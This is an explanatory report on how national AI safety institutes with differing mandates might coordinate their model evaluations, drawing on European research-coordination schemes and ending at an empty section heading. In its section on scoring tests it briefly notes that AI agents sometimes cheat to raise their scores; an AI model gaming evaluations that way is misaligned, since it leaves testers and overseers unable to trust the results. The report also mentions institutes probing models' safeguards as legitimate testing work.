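# Coordinating national AI safety institutes when their mandates and priorities differ

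## What are national AI safety institutes, and how do their mandates differ?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests or studies advanced AI models for safety or security. It mostly examines large general-purpose models built by a few companies, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Britain opened the first institute in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada followed within about a year. The term now also covers bodies with other names and roles. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, the American one has changed its name twice, and the European Union's equivalent, the AI Office, is a regulator that also tests models.

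Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of AI safety institutes. They have reason to work together because the same few models reach every country, and ten teams testing them separately will repeat one another's work. But each government funds its own institute and sets its mandate, and these mandates have diverged. The EU AI Office can fine companies, while Singapore's institute has no such power and writes about how to test models well. The American body has instructions to defend American technology against foreign regulation, which could include the EU's.

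### What an institute does with a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. Its staff first decide exactly what they want to learn, then choose relevant tasks, such as attacks on practice networks. They often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so they can compare models.

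The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A model that fails when a tester types a single question may succeed when it can run code, search the web and try fifty times. So a low score can result from a weak model or from too little effort by the tester. Two institutes that test the same model with different tools and numbers of attempts may report quite different results, even if neither made a mistake.

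After running a test, an institute has to score the answers. A fixed rule works when the task has one right answer; otherwise the institute needs human graders or a second AI model as judge. Singapore's institute has recommended a mix of all three, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Singaporean work also distinguishes a model from a system, which is the whole product around the model, including its tools, data and filters. A model can pass a test that the finished product would fail. Testers also have to read the test records, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) sometimes cheat. In a March slide presentation, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, listed research on how agents try to raise their scores by cheating.

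In pre-release testing, a developer lets an institute use a model that is not yet public. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so testing with them in place shows whether the refusals hold but little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. According to the slides from NIST, companies also waive their terms of service under the American agreements so that institute staff may try to break a model's defences. The institute then reports its results to the company in confidence so that the company can improve those defences.

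Any institute can test a model after release, because the tests use the same product the public has and need no special access. That makes post-release testing the natural starting point for a small institute. Such testing can also find problems that appear only in the finished product, or that nobody knew how to look for at launch. But by then people are already using the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall it.

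GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an example of this last kind. The company published the weights on 16 June 2026, and the American institute then assessed the model, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it and found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both governments spent staff time on the same model, and whether that was wasteful or a useful check depends on what each wanted to know.

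### The Network and who is outside it

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its ten members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became Network Coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

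The British government said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name probably also made agreement easier. By late 2025 the members no longer described the goal of "safety" in the same words, but governments can share "measurement" as a method while disagreeing about what to worry about. The coordinator's job, as announced, is to help shape rigorous approaches to measurement, which doesn't include authority over another member's staff or budget. By the time the same ten members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had run several joint testing exercises and completed a first guidance document.

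China is the most important country outside the Network, but the American and British institutes do test Chinese models. India is also outside, although the members planned to continue their discussions at the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. France is the only EU member state with its own seat, so the others, including Germany and Italy, are represented only through the EU's seat.

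### The changes of 2025

Britain made the first change in February 2025, when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The AI Security Institute's work has stayed broader than its new name might suggest. The institute still describes its task as understanding "the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI" and developing ways to reduce the risks. It has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, and it is helping to plan the response to incidents with autonomous AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

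The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new mandate still centred on work familiar to any other institute, evaluating AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

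Beyond that core, CAISI was also given tasks that belong more to trade and foreign policy. It was told to compare American systems with those of "adversaries" and search the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It was also told to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Guarding against foreign regulation is awkward within the Network, because the EU AI Office, which regulates American models, is also a member.

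When the Network published a list of agreed testing practices in February 2026, NIST added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests and for international approaches to AI evaluation" grounded in good measurement science. The same announcement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), gives CAISI's reasons for taking part: to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". This language is good evidence of how CAISI has to justify the Network at home, but weaker evidence of what its staff do in a technical meeting. By NIST's account, they drew on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests there, which is ordinary measurement work.

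The United States renamed its institute again in 2026. President Trump ordered a change in official vocabulary from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*), and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate on the institute's page is almost identical to the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the documents that matter for the Network predate the change and use the name CAISI.

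CAISSI's chain of command is less settled than its mandate. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cyber directors. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Critics feared political interference with its findings, while others thought that being closer to the President might bring it more prominence and money. NIST has continued to publish guidance on methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift, which means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The other members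 can therefore still read how the Americans think testing should be done, but they learn less about what the tests found.

### The members compared

The table covers eight of the ten members. The other two, South Korea's and Australia's institutes, are also advisers. South Korea's is part of a state electronics research institute, and Australia's, which the government announced in November 2025, is part of the industry department.

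| Body | Stated purpose | Legal powers | Access to unreleased models | Budget or staff | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Understand what advanced AI can do; develop and test ways to reduce risks | None over developers | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Roughly $80 million a year, going by the comparison in ABC News | Directorate of the science and technology department |
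| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Test for national security risks; support American industry and standards | None to approve or block a release | Yes, by voluntary agreement with five large developers | $10 million a year | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department; informal reporting to the White House |
| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine | Can require access to models on the EU market; earlier access depends on the developer | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Part of the European Commission |
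| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research on testing, including tests of whole systems | None over developers | Depends on the developer | S$50 million for its host centre, from 2022 | University research centre, working with the digital regulator |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Methods and guidance for evaluating AI safety | None over developers | Depends on the developer | No firm figure | Inside a government IT agency, with several ministries involved |
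| France, INESIA | Bring together national expertise in evaluating and securing AI | None over developers | Depends on the developer | Draws on the staff of existing bodies | Under the defence and security secretariat and the enterprise directorate |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research on the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them | None over developers | Depends on the developer | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Part of the industry ministry |
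| Kenya | National AI policy; no dedicated institute when it joined | None over developers when it joined | Depends on the developer | No firm figure | Government ministry for digital affairs |

The budget figures are not strictly comparable. Canada's covers five years, Singapore's funds a research centre that also does other work, and the British figure is inferred from a press comparison with the American one.

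### Aims, powers and means

It helps to keep apart three ways in which these bodies differ: in their aims, in their powers and in their means.

The institutes' aims differ in which risks they cover and whose interests they serve. The British, American and European bodies all cover cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act also names harmful manipulation and loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, and British work covers both. The mandate of the American body, CAISI, mentions neither, though the risks it lists are only examples, so it does not rule them out. CAISI also has an interest that no other member can be expected to share. The focus areas in the NIST slides include tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". Testing how vulnerable Chinese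 models are directly serves that interest. Kenya and Canada buy AI from abroad, so they may care more about whether any foreign model works well in local conditions.

The EU AI Office is almost the only one of these bodies with enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, order its withdrawal from the market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers took effect in August 2026. Neither the British nor the American institute is a regulator. The US presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the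 framework for those reviews in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

This matters for cooperation because an adviser and a regulator need different things from a test. An adviser has to persuade a company or a minister, while a regulator may have to defend the result against the company's lawyers and so needs a procedure that an outsider can check. A company that would otherwise show an adviser an unreleased model may also hesitate if the findings could reach a body that can fine it.

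The institutes differ in money, staff and access to models, and an institute with more of one does not necessarily have more of the others. The American center has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

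Though poorly funded, this institute has some of the best access to AI models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, while its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By that month it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It can also call on experts from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies and test in classified settings. Most of these advantages exist because the companies are American, so Singapore and Canada could not gain them by increasing their institutes' budgets.

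The shortage is more obvious among the smaller members. France's INESIA has written advice for evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise, which the AI Security Institute summarised in July 2026. INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those tests find something.

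Aims, powers and means also change at different speeds. Budgets change from year to year. Powers need legislation, and the EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. A minister's announcement can change aims in a day, as happened in the United States on 3 June 2025. If one institute covers a risk on behalf of the other nine, a sudden change in its aims could leave that risk uncovered.

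## Did European governments align their research programmes?

The European Union has been trying since 2000 to coordinate research that its member governments fund separately. The ten members of the Network are in a similar position, although most of the European bodies award research grants, while an AI institute does much of its own testing. The main difficulty in both cases is that nobody outside a country can tell its ministries what to fund. Europe also had help that the Network lacks, including a treaty and a Commission with money to offer. If European governments changed little even with that help, there is no reason to expect coordination to be easier for the Network.

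In 2000, the European Commission argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and Japan in research, partly because its research systems ran side by side and repeated one another's work. The EU then had 15 member states and, according to *ERA-NETs and the realisation of ERA* (Harrap and Boden, 2012), effectively 15 separate research systems alongside the Commission's own programme. It is harder to say how much of the repetition was wasteful. The Commission proposed a "European Research Area", in which national and EU programmes would take account of each other. When it checked progress in 2007, it concluded that national and regional research funding "remains largely uncoordinated".

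### Three instruments

The loosest of the three instruments, the ERA-NET, came first, in 2002. An ERA-NET was a network of the people who run national research programmes, mostly officials from ministries and research councils. The EU paid them to coordinate, and the money for research itself came from national budgets. A country joined only the networks that interested it. The Commission described four steps that a network could take:

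1. exchange information and good practice about existing programmes;
2. identify strategic issues that the programmes have in common;
3. develop joint activities between the programmes;
4. fund joint research across borders.

Networks usually took the fourth step through a joint call, a single competition for research grants that funders from several countries run and pay for together. The first networks only had to reach step two. From 2007 the Commission required new networks to reach at least step three, and networks returning for a second grant to start there. The EU also began to top up the budgets of some joint calls, and from 2014 it made one large joint call a condition of support.

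Funders used the scheme heavily. Niehoff (2014), in *The ERA-NET scheme from FP6 to Horizon 2020*, counted 123 networks, 359 joint calls and more than 3,400 research projects, and put the EU's own spending up to 2013 at €483 million.

Joint Programming Initiatives, which date from 2008, were meant to be more ambitious. Governments, rather than the Commission, chose ten large problems to work on, including dementia and other neurodegenerative diseases, antibiotic resistance, water, oceans and the future of cities. The countries in each initiative agreed on a vision, then on a strategic research agenda setting out what research the problem needed. They were then supposed to carry out the agenda together, with a clear division of labour between national, cross-border and EU programmes. All of this was voluntary. An initiative was no more legally binding than an ERA-NET, and arguably less so,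 since ERA-NET partners at least had a contract with the Commission. Initiatives were supposed to carry more political weight, because ministries had chosen the topics and written the agendas themselves.

Article 185 programmes bind governments most. Article 185 of the EU treaty lets the EU take part in a research programme run by several member states. The Commission must formally propose the programme, and both the Council (the member governments) and the European Parliament must agree to it. The participating countries then commit to integrating their research in one jointly defined programme, which has its own agency or secretariat and gets part of its money from the EU. Only four such programmes existed in 2012, covering technology for older people, the Baltic Sea, research by small companies, and measurement science. National programmes became far more integrated in measurement science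 than in the other three fields.

### What counts as alignment

All three instruments produced plenty of cooperation, but programme alignment requires more than cooperation. *Mutual Learning Exercise* (Kolar and Hunter, 2017) reproduces the official definition, which comes from a working group of the national officials who oversaw joint programming. Under this definition, governments align when they modify "their national programmes, priorities or activities as a consequence of" adopting joint research priorities, with the aim of making research spending more efficient.

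Alignment requires a country to change its national programme because of the joint priorities. A country that sets aside a little money for a joint call each year and leaves the rest of its programme alone has cooperated without aligning. The same is true of a country that signs up to an agenda because it matches what the country was going to fund anyway. By the same standard, to align with the Network, an AI institute would have to start or drop some of its own testing because of what the members had agreed, not just take part in a joint testing exercise.

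The causal part of the definition is hard for outsiders to check because few ministries record why they changed a budget. Most of the evidence therefore comes from officials' own accounts.

### What the networks were aiming for

The earliest useful figures come from NETWATCH, a Commission database of information from network coordinators. Harrap and Boden analysed its 82 networks for 2011, 78 of them ERA-NETs. Coordinators had rated how important various strategic objectives were to their network. Joint calls ranked first and the exchange of information second. Coordination of national programmes, which Harrap and Boden call the main purpose of the scheme, ranked last, just below joint research programmes.

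These are ratings of importance, so they don't measure what the networks achieved, and some coordinators may have thought of a joint call as a form of coordination. Still, the pattern fits what the networks did, since about 60% of them had launched at least one joint call by 2011. A call has a budget, a deadline and a list of winners, and a funder can take part without revisiting any decision about its main programme.

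The second figure is odder. The database held 528 participating organisations, leaving aside mere observers, and only 243 of them named a programme related to the network. Yet the scheme existed to coordinate programmes. Harrap and Boden offer three explanations:

- Some organisations had money for the topic but no distinct programme that they could enter in a database.
- Some named a programme in their application to make themselves eligible, then worked with their partners on whatever interested them all and left the programme out of it.
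- The database was incomplete.

They couldn't tell which explanation was right. The first would mean the scheme had at least brought the right people together, but the second would mean that networks were adding new activities on top of the old ones, which Harrap and Boden warn could lead to "more, but different, fragmentation".

An evaluation of the first 71 ERA-NETs, which the consultancies Matrix Insight and Rambøll finished in 2009, supports the same conclusion. According to Harrap and Boden's summary, the consultants judged that the scheme had succeeded in fostering cooperation but found limited evidence that it had influenced national policy. Participants often saw an ERA-NET as a way to carry out national policy rather than a reason to change it. Five years after the evaluation, Niehoff had those figures on calls and projects but still asked for more evidence of effects on national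 research policies.

### The 2016 evaluation

The Joint Programming Initiatives were meant to align national research programmes, so they should have done better. An expert group that reviewed them in 2012 found governments unexpectedly keen and thought the process had started well. But no initiative had yet produced a joint programme lasting several years. The group told governments to stop treating joint programming as a source of new money for single calls for proposals, and to align the programmes they already had.

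Three years later, the Commission appointed five experts from five countries, chaired by Juan Tomas Hernani, to carry out a fuller test. For *Evaluation of Joint Programming to Address Grand Societal Challenges*, Hunter, Hernani and colleagues (2016) read the initiatives' documents, interviewed their managers, and surveyed national policy officials. They received replies from 33 countries and followed up some of them with interviews. For comparison, they also looked at two mature ERA-NETs, the Article 185 programme on measurement, and an energy technology plan that the Commission led.

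It was too early to say whether any initiative had helped to solve its problem, so the experts looked for signs of progress and scored every initiative on eight indicators. Four concerned progress towards an effect on the problem itself:

- the initiative's position among other European efforts;
- international leadership in research;
- demand for innovative solutions;
- the variety of its joint activities.

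The other four concerned what the member countries had put in:

- investment in joint projects;
- the share of national spending on the topic that the initiative coordinated;
- the degree of national alignment;
- whether the initiative could survive without EU money.

The experts called the scores indicative. They reflect the situation in mid-2015 and depend more on group discussion than on measurement. People, including some of the experts, disputed the national spending indicator in particular, because it could be unfair to an initiative on a very broad subject. The survey and interviews are better evidence, though officials were describing their own governments and had some reason to describe them favourably.

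Fewer than half the countries thought they took an active part at a high level, and only three claimed a "very high" commitment to joint programming. No country claimed that the initiatives had led it to align its research much. Hunter and colleagues concluded that, with some notable exceptions, most countries were not adapting their national research to the agreed agendas or the initiatives' activities. Austria was one of the more committed members, but Rupert Pichler, an official at its innovation ministry, told the researchers that the initiatives weren't visible enough for his country to move money to them from national programmes.

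The experts sorted countries into three groups by how much they took part:

| Group | How they took part | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | In most initiatives and most joint calls, often helping to run them | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Selective players | In fewer initiatives, but active in those | Cyprus, Finland, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Turkey |
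| Marginal players | In one or two at most, with small budgets | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Serbia, Bulgaria, Moldova, Greece, Malta, Luxembourg, Iceland, Faroe Islands |

The groups, including the "leaders", describe countries' participation, not whether they aligned their research programmes. A country can join nearly every call without changing its domestic programme. Most leaders expected only to maintain their current level of participation, while most marginal players hoped to do more.

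Norway and Italy were exceptions. Norway set up a committee for each initiative, with every interested ministry on it, and its research ministry told the experts that the initiatives were "not an add-on". Italy went further in health research, where it decided that national schemes would no longer fund topics eligible for funding through an initiative. This is one of the clearest cases of alignment in the evaluation, because Italy restricted its own schemes.

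The experts also thought alignment was easier for neurodegenerative diseases, which most countries already had on their research agenda, than for antibiotic resistance, where the initiative first had to find out country by country who was funding what. Oceans and cities were harder still because so many ministries had an interest in them. But where countries already agree, a shared agenda has little to change, so close agreement is weak evidence that the initiative caused it.

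The best defence of the initiatives is that governments made "alignment" an explicit goal only in 2013, at a conference in Dublin, and some of the agendas were newer than that. Officials also didn't all understand the word in the same way, and many countries were cutting budgets after the financial crisis. Hunter and colleagues accepted that it was perhaps a little early to judge, but they doubted that all ten initiatives would ever win enough national support to become truly joint programmes.

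In their *Statement of the 10 Chairs of Joint Programming Initiatives* (April 2016), the JPI Chairs welcomed the evaluation but objected to comparisons between initiatives, which differ in complexity, maturity and scope. They also insisted that an initiative is a strategic platform for alignment and more than a way of funding research. The objection to comparisons somewhat weakens the scores, but not the finding about national programmes, which rests on what governments reported and which the chairs didn't dispute. They promised to seek stronger political commitment and better coordination within countries. They also promised "baselines and scales" for measuring alignment, which apparently still had no agreed measure eight years after joint programming began.

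### What gets in the way inside a country

A research ministry that wants to align its programmes often can't do so alone. To find out why, officials from ten countries, with Germany observing, met in workshops in 2016 and 2017 and compared how their systems worked. Each country rated how well aligned it was on 16 factors and how hard it would be to improve. Kolar and Hunter led the independent experts who assisted. Hunter had also drafted the 2016 evaluation, so the two sources aren't fully independent, but the workshops covered what happens within each country in far more detail.

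One obstacle is that the ministries concerned don't talk to each other enough. A research ministry usually sends the delegate to Brussels, while another ministry is responsible for water, farming or disease. That other ministry may have its own research money and may never have heard of the initiative. The 2016 evaluation had already found initiatives spending scarce staff time on national delegates who had no authority to make decisions. The participants admired France's solution, a "mirror group" for each initiative that meets about twice a year. In these groups, the interested ministries and research organisations agree on the position the French delegates will take.

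Funding is a problem even where ministries agree. Many countries fund research through a few large competitions that are open to every field and select proposals on quality, so they have no separate budget for antibiotic resistance to align. Hernani noted in his foreword to the 2016 evaluation that European collaboration on a specialised topic tends to produce a small ad hoc budget out of general research funds. This budget pays for the joint project but leaves the main programme unchanged. Sweden, which has research councils of this kind, dealt with the problem by reserving a central budget to top up what a council contributes to a joint activity.

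National rules also make joint funding difficult. A funding agency may not be allowed to fund companies or certain kinds of research, and most of the countries in the workshops found it difficult to put even small sums into a common fund. National budget calendars also differ. Everyone would like compatible rules, but they disagree about what those rules should be. Spanish officials told Hunter and colleagues that joint projects should follow the EU's standard rules for cooperative research, whereas France wanted the financial rules to fit each country's peculiarities better.

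Estonia, a small country, found a way around the first two obstacles. It had no research programmes devoted to particular topics. Its education and research ministry began to share the cost of a scientific counsellor in each of the other ministries, whose job includes maintaining contact between that ministry and the research side. The research council also offered to add central money and coordinate a joint call if the ministry responsible for the subject paid part of the cost. A ministry with little to spend could therefore join a European call for a fraction of the price. Kolar and Hunter report that Estonia took part in more cross-border projects as a result.

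A country can take part in more joint projects without changing its national programme. When the group overseeing joint programming surveyed its delegates in 2019, Estonia was among six respondents who saw some relevance in the claim that joint programming added nothing in particular to their national policy. Estonia also reported that its other ministries had become more aware of international cooperation. The arrangement seems to have fixed the problem of participation but done much less to align national programmes.

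That survey is the best later check on the 2016 findings. Amanatidou (2021) analysed the answers from 21 countries and the Belgian region of Flanders (*ERA-LEARN / GPC analysis of the impact of JPP and JPIs*). Sixteen of the 22 respondents said the joint agendas had "moderate" or "limited" influence on national policy. Asked about their national system as a whole, 20% reported significant influence, 35% moderate, 35% limited and 10% none. The respondents were the officials who ran joint programming, so these figures may well overstate the influence.

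Even so, alignment had improved a little. Amanatidou collected cases such as an Irish marine research strategy that used the oceans initiative's agenda, and Norwegian strategies on antibiotic resistance and neurodegenerative disease that grew out of two other initiatives. Fifteen respondents had set up a national coordination body at least partly because of joint programming. But the most important barrier was still the difficulty of allocating national money to joint activities. By then, governments had endorsed joint programming more than ten years earlier, so it was no longer too soon to judge the results.

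### European Partnerships, and after 2027

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, now groups the successors to these schemes with the EU's joint programmes with industry under the name European Partnerships. The initiative on cities, for example, led to a partnership called Driving Urban Transitions. The European Commission's *Performance of European Partnerships* (2024) analysed 43 partnerships and the part that each of the 27 member states played in them. *European Commission publishes Annual Report on RTD Activities*, a summary of the Commission's latest monitoring by ERA-LEARN, the EU-funded project that supports the partnerships, reports that 54 were active by the end of 2025. The Commission regards them as a key instrument for coordinating research investment. Like the number of joint calls in 2014, the number of partnerships is evidence of activity, but a government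 can add to it without changing anything at home. ERA-LEARN staff say attention has recently shifted from creating partnerships towards making the existing ones fit together.

The rules for 2028 to 2034 are still under negotiation. The Commission proposed a programme of €175 billion in July 2025, with a limited number of partnerships and a plan for withdrawing EU money from each. The member governments agreed on most of their position in June 2026. ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026) explains that they want a say in choosing the partnerships, and want the choice made early enough for countries to budget for it. They would keep Article 185. The Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) adds a cap on the share of collaborative research money that partnerships may take. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon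 plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that in November the European Parliament's research committee asked for €200 billion.

The Council, which represents the member governments, has proposed a single award procedure to deal with the clash of rules. At present, an applicant to a joint call may face national eligibility checks, national funding rules and sometimes separate national reporting, as well as a central competition. The new procedure would replace these layers, and an EU body or another appointed organisation would run the call, evaluate the proposals and select the winners. The Spanish officials had asked for something close to this ten years earlier. Each government would still be responsible for its own contribution under national rules, and the procedure would not oblige any ministry to change what it funds at home.

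The national funders are wary. In a statement that same June, their association, Science Europe (2026), called it crucial that research funders and research organisations stay fully involved in developing, running and governing the partnerships. The funders have some reason to worry, since they own the programmes that were supposed to align, and a central procedure simplifies joint calls partly by taking work away from them.

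## When is duplicated work wasteful?

European governments tried to coordinate their research partly to stop paying for the same work several times. The members of the Network have the same motive. But "duplication" can mean several things, and not all of them waste money.

Two teams may do the same work because neither knows about the other. This is the clearest case of waste, since either team could have used the other's result and worked on something else. Teams may also knowingly compete to answer the same question sooner or better. Competition means funding some teams that fail, but often nobody could have predicted which ones. Or a team may deliberately repeat a test to check whether the first result was right. Britain and the United States both tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but an outsider can't easily tell which of these reasons applied.

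### What the ERA-NETs did about duplication

EU officials have mostly treated duplication as waste. Doussineau, Harrap and colleagues (2014), in *An assessment of the impact of the FP7 ERA-NET scheme*, describe the overall aim as a research system with "no useless duplication of effort". A later EU review of progress since 2020, available on EU Monitor, still warns that duplicating research investment would be "counterproductive".

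The most direct evidence on whether the ERA-NETs helped comes from the 2009 evaluation of the first 71 networks. The evaluators received survey replies from 64 network coordinators and 432 of about 900 participants, and held 156 interviews. One question asked participants how far the network had influenced their country's national programmes. Matrix-Rambøll's *Evaluation and impact assessment of the ERA-NET scheme* (2009) gives these answers, among others:

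| Possible effect | Some influence | No influence | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opportunities for cross-border research | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Less duplication between national programmes | 38% | 47% | 16% |
| Ending existing programmes in some subjects | 34% | 53% | 12% |
| Starting programmes on newly identified subjects | 34% | 51% | 15% |

More than a third of participants saw some effect on duplication, but that figure probably overstates the effect. Participants could choose a low, moderate or high degree of influence, and the published percentage seems to combine all three.

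A bigger problem is that the survey question was about duplication between national programmes "in your country", but the scheme was supposed to reduce duplication between countries. A French official could have answered yes because two French agencies had stopped funding the same subject, even if France and Germany were still repeating each other's work. The official summary, the European Commission's *FP6 ERA-NET Study* (2009), leaves out "in your country" and reports that duplication "between national programmes" was reduced to a limited extent.

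In interviews, a French energy funding agency told the evaluators that comparing notes with its neighbours had led it to identify parallel projects in other countries. Participants in Britain mentioned that the network on solar power had built a database of research projects across the EU. These are sensible remedies for duplication that happens because funders don't know about each other's projects. But after finding a parallel project, somebody still has to decide whether to drop one of the two, and as many participants saw an influence on starting programmes as on ending them.

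An expert review of the scheme in 2006 was less cautious and, according to Harrap and Boden, counted the reduction of unnecessary duplication among the scheme's benefits. But the joint calls were too small to remove much duplication by themselves. Doussineau and colleagues put them at 0.37% of European governments' research budgets in 2011.

Harrap and Boden feared that the networks would add to fragmentation, and they report that the Commission's own staff had already warned in 2007 of a mass of networks with little strategic focus. An expert group on research programmes also worried about new overlaps, and about joint calls too small to make a difference. The survey offers some evidence of overlap. A quarter of participants said their ERA-NET overlapped with at least one other in their country. In energy the figure was 44%, although only 27 energy participants replied.

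### Why duplication is hard to measure

After reviewing the European Research Area (ERA) in 2007, the European Commission set up an expert group on the rationales for the ERA. The group doubted that Europe had more duplicated research than competition needs. It accepted that every country gives priority to biotechnology, but within that field the Netherlands was strong in plant genomics and Ireland in applications for the dairy industry.

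The amount of duplication an analyst finds depends on how narrowly the research categories are drawn. Suppose two countries each spend €10 million a year on biotechnology. If the analyst treats biotechnology as one category, their spending overlaps completely. If the analyst splits it into plants and dairy, and each country funds a different one, the overlap falls to zero. If the categories are fine enough, no two projects are ever the same, so there is no duplication by definition.

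The Expert Group concluded that the extent of duplication was "likely to be exaggerated" by broad categories, and called for more research. Its evidence was a couple of examples, which show how a count can go wrong but not that duplication in Europe was low. Four years later, Harrap and Boden were still asking for a clearer definition of when two efforts are so similar that they waste resources, and when they are different enough to provide the variety that research needs.

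A more practical approach is to ask whether a team would still do its own work if it already had the other team's result. The answer depends on what the team needs the result for. A regulator, for instance, might need to run its own test where an adviser could rely on another team's.

Competition needs a different test, because its value depends on what people do with the results. American research money comes from many sources, including separate agencies for defence, health and energy, although Europeans often contrast the United States with their own fragmented system. The Expert Group thought the benefits outweighed any duplication from having many funders, because American project officers can move money towards the approaches that are working. The Network, like Europe's national programmes at the time, has nobody who can do this. Ten institutes that try ten methods of elicitation gain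 from the variety only if they find out which method worked best and the other nine are willing to adopt it.

Officials also worried that separate national efforts would each be too small to succeed. The Expert Group reviewed the research and found that the minimum size for an effective team is low. A British review put the best size for a research team at no more than five to nine people, not counting junior researchers, and found that larger departments produced more only in proportion to their size. So merging two teams of eight wouldn't obviously make each person more productive. However, these studies mostly measured productivity by publications, and an AI institute also needs computing power and access to models. The Expert Group also thought that size matters more for whole institutions, where specialists in different fields can share equipment and combine their skills. An institute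 that wants to test for both biological and cyber risks could therefore be too small overall, even if each of its teams is large enough.

### Where repetition helps in an AI evaluation

"Testing the same model for cyber risk" is as broad a category as "biotechnology". Splitting an evaluation into steps makes it easier to see what a second institute would gain by repeating each one.

The first step is negotiating access to the model. Lawyers and security staff on both sides have to agree who may use it, for how long and under what conditions. Doing this twice adds nothing to what anyone knows about the model, but an institute with its own agreement can carry on if another loses access or changes its aims.

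Testing a model requires software that gives it tools, runs the tasks and records what happens. Building this software takes a lot of engineering, most of which is the same whatever the institute wants to test. Britain's institute already offers other institutes its testing platform, Inspect. Sharing software saves a lot of work, but a bug in it could distort everyone's results in the same way. The institutes could guard against that by occasionally running a few tasks in different software, which is much less work than each building a complete platform.

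Repeating a test is most useful when each institute writes its own tasks, because any set of tasks covers only part of an ability. Suppose one institute tests whether a model can break into practice networks, and all of those networks happen to run similar software. A second institute that reused these tasks would have the same gap in its testing, but if it wrote its own, it might find that the model can break into networks that run different software.

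Having a second institute run the same tasks may or may not be wasteful, depending on how it runs them. Repeating them with identical settings shows how much scores vary by chance and may catch a set-up mistake, but the first institute can do most of that itself. The second institute learns more by using its own elicitation methods. If its scores are much higher, the first institute's elicitation was probably too weak.

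Interpreting test results a second time takes little work because the test records already exist. A second reader may notice that a model cheated on a task or failed because a tool was broken. Two institutes may also draw different conclusions from the same score because they advise on different decisions, so their interpretations don't really duplicate each other.

### Independent errors and copied errors

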